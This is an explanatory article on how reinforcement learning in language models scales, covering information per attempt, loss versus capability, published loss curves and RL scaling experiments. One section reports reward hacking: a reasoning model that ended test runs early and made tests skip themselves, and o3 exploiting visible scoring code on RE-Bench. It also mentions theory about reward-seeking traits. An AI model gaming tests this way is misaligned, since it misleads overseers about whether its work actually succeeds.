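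If reinforcement learning always yielded a 30,000th as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and nothing else differed, its curve would have the same slope and would only lie further to the right on a logarithmic compute axis. The slope would change only if the disadvantage grew with scale, which could happen if attempts became longer. Suppose the reducible error falls as the 0.1 power of the information received, and each tenfold increase in compute goes into tasks with attempts twice as long. Information then rises only fivefold, and the exponent for compute drops from 0.10 to 0.07. Whether real training behaves like this depends on how the length of attempts grows with compute, which developers rarely publish.

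### Whether a few bits are enough

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, initially agreed with Ord but found it increasingly hard to explain why reinforcement learning worked so well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) describes large gains after as few as ten updates. With the batch size that Khatri and colleagues used, ten updates involve 7,680 attempts, and the results of those attempts carry at most 7,680 bits, less than a kilobyte.

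Millidge's explanation is that the bits in a reward concern exactly what developers want. Most of what a model learns from predicting a token in the middle of a solution has little to do with whether the solution works, so for that purpose it is noise. As evidence, he points to training a model token by token on its own successful attempts. If only the number of bits mattered, this should work much better than training on rewards, because it gives far more bits per attempt, but he reports that it works less well.

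Millidge labels the account speculative, and arguments about which bits are valuable have a poor record of predicting which methods will scale. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled an older version of the account, an early intuition there that minimising next-token loss would not lead to intelligence because the important part was so small a share of the loss that noise would obscure it. Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese summary and partial transcript of a podcast conversation, quotes him as adding that next-token prediction turned out to work.

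Millidge accepts the count of bits, and concludes that reinforcement learning can succeed only where the required change is a short distance from the starting model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) provides evidence that such changes are nearby, reporting that versions of a model specialised in diverse tasks lie densely around its pretrained weights. If one in a million nearby settings of the weights were good at some task, about 20 bits would be enough to single one out. But a method that relies on finding nearby changes should eventually run out of them. Millidge's account therefore explains fast early gains better than it supports a power law over many orders of magnitude.

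Developers can also change the pass rate by choosing different problems. Replacing problems that the model solves 1% of the time with problems it solves half the time raises the information per attempt twelvefold. A curriculum does this throughout training by supplying harder problems as the model improves. Self-play provides a curriculum automatically, because an equally strong opponent wins about half the games, and this may be one reason why Jones found such regular scaling in Hex. For mathematics or office work, someone has to provide problems of suitable difficulty at every stage. A scaling curve measured while such problems are plentiful will bend if they run out, even if the algorithm stays the same and compute grows as planned.

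Another remedy is mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model predicts tokens in text that resembles the target tasks. Millidge and Patel both think a model needs a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning starts, and mid-training helps it reach one. According to Zhang, Millidge thinks mid-training on synthetic reasoning takes a model 80% of the way to its final state after reinforcement learning. If that is roughly right, much of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning comes from a stage with a signal at every token, where the pretraining theories are more likely to apply. A curve that plots the final score against reinforcement learning compute alone would then leave out the stage that produced most of the improvement.

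### Averaging over many tasks

Millidge and Schulman made these remarks on Patel's podcast, in the episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (11 September 2026). The third guest, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, gave the best reason in the discussion to expect smooth curves from reinforcement learning. In Zhang's account, he compared the smooth pretraining loss to an average over many hidden jumps, and said reinforcement learning behaves similarly. The pass rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, but across dozens of tasks the jumps average out to steady progress. He also attributed this progress to generalisation from shorter tasks to longer ones.

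This is the mechanism of Michaud and colleagues applied to rewards, with the jumps produced by the S-curve from the replicator equation. Averaging over many tasks does smooth out the jumps. If each of 50 tasks jumps at its own independent level of compute, the average pass rate will typically differ from a smooth curve by about 7 percentage points near the middle of its climb. With 1,000 tasks, the typical difference will be less than 2 points.

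The shape of the smooth average curve depends on how the tasks' jumps are spread over compute. If the success rate on every task jumps from near 0 to near 100%, the average at a given level of compute is the share of tasks whose jumps lie below that level. In one invented collection of 1,000 tasks, the jumps are spread evenly over six tenfold increases in compute. In a second collection of the same size, half the tasks have jumps spread evenly over the first three increases, and the model never solves the rest.

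| Tenfold increases in compute | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% |

The two collections give the same smooth line up to the third increase, so a forecaster could not tell which one they had, however carefully they fitted it. In pretraining, the frequencies of skills in human writing spread out the jumps. Those frequencies have a long tail that nobody designed, so completely mastering one skill does little to disrupt the trend, because there is always a rarer one to learn. An RLVR task collection is a finite list that developers chose. Its spread of difficulty could resemble a power law, but no theory requires it to.

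The argument also holds only if the tasks are learned more or less independently. Tasks that depend on the same missing skill will improve suddenly at the same time, and in the video game Craftax, one reward can suppress learning from another. Averaging over such tasks can leave steps or reversals in the curve.

On the podcast, O'Neill described a different kind of averaging. He said that Moore's law was a straight line that depended on many separate inventions, and that language models were similar, with reinforcement learning arriving as returns from pretraining diminished. Like other trends over time, such a line is little help in predicting how far any one method will scale.

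### The start of a theory for reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to build a theory of reinforcement learning in language models without borrowing from pretraining. The most prominent attempt is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026). *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for how training pressures make a model's traits more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

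The framework explains why a behaviour spreads during training, and it is meant for finding the causes of dangerous behaviour. It does not fill the gap in step 2. A scaling law for performance would have to relate the pass rate at the end of a run to the run's compute, which requires knowing how the pressures change as the model improves and the tasks get harder. Solving a type of problem could perhaps count as a trait, and the framework might then become part of such a law.

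A related toy model, *Physics of RL*, produces a pattern labeled "scaling laws" in the paper's title. When reward-seeking reasoning is rarer at the start, training must be more diverse for that reasoning to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it does not is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. This line relates diversity to the reasoning's starting probability, but it does not predict how capable the model will be.

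*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) addresses performance itself, for deep reinforcement learning in general. Korkmaz shows theoretically that the ranking of algorithms with little data need not match their ranking with plentiful data. She also concludes from large experiments that the field's standard methods of comparison led a line of earlier research to incorrect conclusions.

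## How loss relates to capability

The pretraining laws predict loss, but forecasts are usually about what a model will be able to do. Predicting capability from loss requires a second relation, between a model's loss and its scores on tasks, and that relation has a much weaker track record than the pretraining laws.

### Smooth losses and sudden scores

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time (0.90²⁰). At 98% per step, it will finish 67% of the time. A small improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore take a model from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

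The same arithmetic works for loss. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of the accuracy per step, the chance of finishing n steps is e^(−nℓ). The table assumes that ℓ halves with every tenfold increase in compute, so ℓ follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor.

| Compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
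| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | 99% | 78% | 8% |

The loss falls smoothly throughout this table, but someone testing the 20-step task would report a breakthrough, while someone testing only the 200-step task would see almost no progress until the last row. A task with ten times as many steps needs about 2,100 times the compute for the same success rate. Time-horizon trends, which track the length of task a model can complete, depend on a similar conversion between compute and task length.

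Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of score. When GPT-3 models of increasing size did arithmetic, the share of exactly correct answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the answers by edit distance, the number of symbols one would have to change to correct them, and the improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the abilities other researchers had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores that give no credit for a near miss.

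The jumps are real for anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct, since one wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. But they are not evidence that anything abrupt happened inside the model. Reinforcement learning researchers similarly have to choose between measures, such as Elo ratings and average return.

A forecaster can sometimes predict a jump in the success rate by tracking its negative logarithm, nℓ, which falls steadily even while the success rate barely moves. OpenAI used a similar measure to forecast GPT-4's result on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was accurate. The method only works if the small models sometimes succeed, and at a success rate of 0.03%, it takes thousands of attempts to see a single success.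 OpenAI also reported a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### How often scores follow loss

The 20-step example uses the loss on the task's own steps. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to any particular task, so it is less closely related to a task score.

Multiple-choice tests further weaken the relation between loss and capability. Suppose a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.40, but its probability for the most likely wrong option also rises, from 0.35 to 0.45. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, yet the model still gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this as a major obstacle in a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). To predict the score,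 a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, which the usual scaling laws don't cover.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on 46 tasks to check how often the connection holds, and found that the score followed a predictable trend in 39% of them. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. The 39% depends on which tasks are included and how close a fit is required, so it isn't a general success rate. Still, a forecaster who has only a loss curve can't assume that the score on a given task will follow it.

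### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until late 2026, outsiders could not make this comparison for the most capable models because developers kept the losses secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models (the models after pretraining) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that most AI techniques make use of intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

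According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the drawbacks are that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss could lead them to use more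 reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

To illustrate the first drawback, Anthropic listed OpenAI's losses alongside scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic adapted its index from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and added many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones (see the reference page *Epoch AI*). Epoch AI's own scores, in the last column, put the four models in the same order.

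| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. Before reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 6 points a year. At that rate, an 18-point gain would have taken about three years, but OpenAI released o3 11 months after GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index.

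Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses were nearly equal, but oaoage gives their scores as 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI's index rose by 27 points between those two models.

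OpenAI measured the equal losses on the base models, before reinforcement learning, so they don't show that reinforcement learning leaves prediction unchanged. They indicate that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 started from base models of about equal strength. Because the comparison roughly holds pretraining constant, the large difference in scores must come mostly from what happened after pretraining, including how the finished models use their reasoning.

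Loss still matters for capability. GPT-4.5 presumably outperforms GPT-4o partly because its base model is better, and Raschka was struck by how well log-perplexity still tracks perceived performance.

### What the paired figures leave open

The rate of return on reinforcement learning compute can't be calculated from these figures, because the disclosures do not include the amounts used for o1 and o3. On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 6.5 points more than o1. If OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3, the gain was 6.5 points per tenfold increase, but if it used a thousand times as much, the gain was only about 2. Those rates would lead to very different forecasts. Two models are also too few to tell whether the returns are constant, falling or about to reach a limit.

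Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months as the change in reinforcement learning, developers also began spending more compute on each answer and having models write out their reasoning. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks set up that way. If so, the gains depend on which tasks developers train models on as well as on how much compute they spend.

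The ECI puts AI models on a common scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. But the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so a 10-point gain at 130 may not be the same improvement as a 10-point gain at 150.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to separate progress that comes from lower loss from progress that doesn't. It fits the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to release date and the loss of the base model. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about half of that progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

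Ivanov calculated the losses on web text, code and other data written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the choice of data made little difference. That weakens one objection to OpenAI's figures, that recent models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. But the release date in Ivanov's fit stands in for every improvement outside pretraining. More reinforcement learning compute, better recipes and longer reasoning all contribute to the 6.9 points, and the fit can't separate their effects. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

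According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also wrote in the post that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied to the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The table above makes such thresholds look doubtful, since at a loss of about 0.90, one model scored 127 and another scored 149.

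It is also hard to know how much compute it would take to reach the window. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown loss floor among the problems with the measure. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the reducible loss if the floor for this code is 0.50, but 64% if the floor is 0.65. With the compute exponent of 0.178 implied by the Chinchilla results, the drop takes about 6 times the compute in the first case and about 290 times in the second. Better algorithms could reduce either figure.

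In principle, a model's loss can be completely unrelated to its capability. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because giving zero probability to a single token that appears in the text makes the loss infinite. They think auditors would easily catch this trick but worry about subtler ones.

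### The break of early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to loss against release date in OpenAI's chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR's estimate of the ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

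Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the text, and an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart leaves out some real progress before 2026 and makes the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

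The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the numbers but interprets them differently. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied a backlog of improvements all at once, using spare compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is correct, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

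Suppose OpenAI's research improved the loss at a steady rate, but for two years its released models improved by only 0.022 a year. If the company then released the whole backlog of improvements in the nine months after February 2026, a rough calculation shows that an underlying rate of about 0.06 a year would be enough to produce both slopes. Extending the steep line would then overestimate future progress by a factor of two to three.

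Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. In an update that Techkoll describes, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly. METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the slopes are comparable. Both charts plot loss against date, so they don't show how much compute the improvement took. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and often far less.

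METR found no break in the ECI or in its own capability index when the decline in OpenAI's loss accelerated sevenfold. If loss determined capability, the acceleration should have shown up in both indices. The ECI had its break 17 months earlier, in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared and the yearly gain in the best score rose from 6 points to 14. OpenAI's capability therefore sped up while its loss was nearly flat.

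METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Neither capability index limits how much a model can write, so models that use tokens better can score higher without a change in loss. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly at using tokens up to 2025 and mostly at prediction since then, while their overall capability rose fairly steadily.

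In the 20-step task, for example, a model with 90% accuracy per step finishes 12% of the time. If it learns to reread its work and fix half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 95% and it finishes 36% of the time. If it fixes four fifths of them, it finishes 67% of the time, the same as a model with 98% accuracy per step that can't check its work. The base model's loss need not change in either case.

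METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its research reports. The idea would explain both mismatches with one mechanism. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, is compatible with it but discusses only capability. The pseudonymous writer finds that the slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024 and that the slope of Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Even if that is right, it is unclear how long the new slope lasts or how much compute each point requires.

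### When the reward rises and the quality falls

A pretrained model can normally lower its loss on unseen text only by predicting that text better. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to raise a score, which is usually a proxy for what the developers want. When a higher score no longer reflects what they want, further training can make the model worse even as the score improves.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using the older kind of reinforcement learning in which a second model supplies the rewards. They needed a cheap replacement for human judgement, so they let a large reward model define true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained language models to please one of the imitators, and had the large model grade the results. The imitator's score kept going up. The true score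 rose, peaked and fell, following a curve close to

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point (the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence), and α and β are fitted constants. The peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), and by about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score is 1.0 at a distance of 1 and 1.7 at a distance of 3. It peaks at 1.8 near 4.5 and is back almost to zero at 12. A forecaster who saw only the runs up to 3 would have good reason to expect slowing progress, but not a collapse.

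The constants changed smoothly with the size of the imitating model, so someone who knew the true scores could predict even the decline fairly well. In ordinary training, nobody has the true scores, and developers mainly see the score that keeps rising.

RLVR replaces the learned reward with a program, which is harder to exploit but checks only what its designers thought of. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an advanced reasoning model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model found ways to end the program before all the tests had run, which the checker counted as a pass, and to make tests skip themselves. Both tricks earned the reward whether or not the code worked. The researchers caught the problem by using another model to read the first one's reasoning, since the pass rate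 alone would have shown only improvement.

The same habit can distort benchmark scores after training. Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 exploited the scoring in 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a larger collection of mostly software tasks. In the RE-Bench tasks, the model could see the scoring code. Unless testers inspect the attempts and reject the exploits, a rising curve on such a benchmark mixes skill at research with skill at exploiting the scorer, and even a smooth curve doesn't show how much each contributes.

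## What experiments on reinforcement learning scaling found

Some researchers have directly measured how reinforcement learning scales, so predictions for the setups they studied don't have to be inferred from pretraining scaling laws. They first had to find a score that improves smoothly with compute.

In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The scoring rules therefore produce bends in a chart of the average score, or mean return, against compute. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaced the score with a measure it called intrinsic performance, the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach that score. If that minimum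 is 10¹⁵ FLOP for an average of 10 points, every agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, however much compute its own training took.

On this scale, the results followed a power law:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps the agent has played, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues had used an equation of the same form for pretraining loss. The intrinsic performance equation fitted results from three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and an artificial task of labelling digits. It helps a developer divide compute between a larger model and more play, but it can't forecast a score because it measures performance in units of compute.

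The exponent relating the best model size to compute ranged from about 0.40 to 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for language. Hilton and colleagues thought their measurements were too rough to rule out a true exponent of 0.5 in every task, partly because they took their small-budget results from partway through longer runs. In the digit task, they also varied how far ahead the algorithm looked for rewards, up to 256 steps. This mostly changed the constants rather than the exponents, which is slight evidence that longer tasks shift a scaling curve without flattening it.

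### The S-curve in language models

The largest of these experiments on language models is the 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted pass rates with the S-curve introduced earlier, in which A is the ceiling, C_mid is the halfway point and B sets the steepness. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fits because early scores rose quickly and did not yet follow the curve.

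The study also tried the form used for pretraining, a power law that approaches a limit. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the power law predicted a limit of 100% for the pass rate, but the actual curve levelled off near 65%. Leaving out more of the early data changed the estimate to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases. The power law found the right limit only when fitted to the late part of the run, so it is of little use for deciding whether to pay for that part.

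The main test fitted the S-curve to those first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the curve. However, the published constants for this run are a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. With those values, the curve reaches 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore tested a predicted rise of at most 3 percentage points, and a forecast of no further gain would have been nearly as accurate. A similar test on a larger mixture-of-experts model fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 45,000, over which the curve rose from 90% to 98% of its total gain. Both tests show that training stayed stable and that the plateau was real, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an early fit can predict the steep part of the curve.

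### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

The performance ceiling differed between recipes. Storing the numbers in the network's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and the mixture-of-experts model had a ceiling of 0.710. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of one another, so Khatri and colleagues treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

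The effect of one choice can depend on the others. When the researchers combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling barely changed. Within that recipe, even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped the larger one. A developer therefore can't predict the ceiling of a new recipe by adding up published effects.

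Some recipes lead early and lose later. ScaleRL with a batch size of 768 has a midpoint of about 2,500 GPU-hours, while the version with a batch size of 2,048 has its midpoint at 10,900 but a higher ceiling. The table uses the published constants and assumes that both start from a pass rate of 30%:

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
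| 40,000 | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

Choosing between the two by their scores alone at 16,000 GPU-hours would favor the one that does worse at 100,000. Fitting the curves is meant to prevent this mistake, and it would help here as long as the early data were enough to estimate both ceilings accurately.

The S-curve has no term for training instability. The recipe the researchers started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. In both cases, the model's attempts had grown so long that a growing share hit the length limit. At the smaller batch size, training usually became unstable once the limit cut off 10% to 15% of attempts. The successful extrapolations come from recipes the researchers had selected for stability, so they don't show how often an untried recipe will keep following the curve fitted to its early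 training.

### From small models to a larger one

A developer may also want to know how a larger model will respond to the same training. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained the Qwen2.5 family of models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the failure rate L, the share of held-out problems the model gets wrong, and fitted

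log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

The slope k, which they call learning efficiency, says how fast failures fall as compute grows. It rises with model size N but can never exceed K_max. When the researchers fitted the formula to the models of up to 32 billion parameters, K_max was 0.152 and N₀ was 17.4 billion. The following slopes come from those constants:

| Parameters | Slope k | Failures left after ten times the compute |
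|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 99% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 90% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 80% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 75% |
| No limit | 0.152 | 70% |

The slope predicted for the 72-billion-parameter model, which was held out of the fit, closely matched its training run. However, that model is only 2.25 times the size of the largest one used in the fit, and the prediction covered only the slope. The equations include no formula for E(N), which sets the level of the line. The saturation is also partly an extrapolation, since the family has no model larger than 72 billion parameters. If the predicted slope of 0.122 held indefinitely, halving the 72-billion-parameter model's failures would take nearly 300 times the compute.

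Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models and found that the same formula fitted with an R² above 0.99. They concluded that the law does not depend on the architecture, but its constants differed between the two model families. For models already trained to follow instructions, K_max was 0.144 in the Qwen family and 0.074 in the Llama family. Even at unlimited model size, ten times the compute would remove 28% of failures in Qwen models and only 16% in Llama models.

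This straight line has no floor, so it implies that failures can shrink towards zero, whereas the S-curve levels off at a ceiling. Both can fit the same data over a limited range. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues note that their learning curves look S-shaped and give a second formula, with a floor, that also fits closely. To extend this formula to the largest model, they had to set two of its constants using that model's own run. Their experiments therefore support predictions about the next stretch of training better than predictions about where performance will level off.

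Two of their other results help show where such a curve applies. Repeating the same problems up to 25 times did not visibly hurt performance as long as the total amount of training stayed the same, though 100 repeats led to overfitting. In pretraining, by contrast, 16 passes over a text help only about as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much fresh text. A likely reason for the difference is that in RLVR the model writes new attempts each time it sees a problem. The gains were also limited to mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions hardly changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

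### Dividing a fixed budget

In pretraining, the loss at a given level of compute depends on the split between model size and data. Reinforcement learning has more ways to split the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count compute as the number of attempts the model makes:

C = B_p · n · M

B_p is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, a budget of about a million attempts allows 4,096 updates with 8 attempts at each problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts at each.

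The researchers used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such splits in three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With a small n, the models improved quickly and then levelled off, while with a larger n they kept improving for longer. The best n therefore rose with the budget before levelling off. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best n levelled off at 512 attempts, and 2,048 did no better. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best n levelled off at a lower value, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved and so learned nothing from.

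A curve measured with 8 attempts per problem levels off at a height that depends partly on that number, so the height is not a fixed ceiling. A developer who raises n, the number of attempts per problem, as the budget grows will do better than the curve predicts. Similarly, the best pretraining curve requires choosing a new split between model size and data at every budget. Khatri and colleagues found that n hardly mattered, but they only varied it between 8 and 32 and kept the total number of attempts per update fixed.

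The best n also depends on the starting model and the problems. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best n stopped rising at 256, and raising n to 512 led to overfitting. Two terms that Cheng and colleagues added to keep training stable on easier problems destabilised it on harder ones, so the training settings needed attention too. Their main curves describe the best splits among budgets they had already run. They built those curves from the points at which a run set a new record. This is a reasonable way to find the best achievable score, but it tends to favour lucky measurements.

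Training on many problems at once also lowered the model's pass rate on some of them from 30–60% to near zero, because updates that helped with other problems interfered. More attempts per problem reduced this effect and spread the gains more evenly.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess

In all of these studies of language models, someone else had done the pretraining. Shen and colleagues wanted to control both stages, which would be far too expensive with large language models, so in July 2026 they used chess. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible moves, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of the two stages, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters and up to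 about 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. They fitted

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles the model solves. L is its pretraining loss, N its number of parameters and T its number of pretraining tokens. C is the reinforcement learning compute, and C_ref is a reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at that reference level and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

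Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well, and the ranking of models by loss matched their ranking by score more closely as reinforcement learning went on. By the published constants, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the predicted score at the reference level from 24% to 43%. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase. The same pattern appeared in mathematics with 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, each pretrained for a different length of time.

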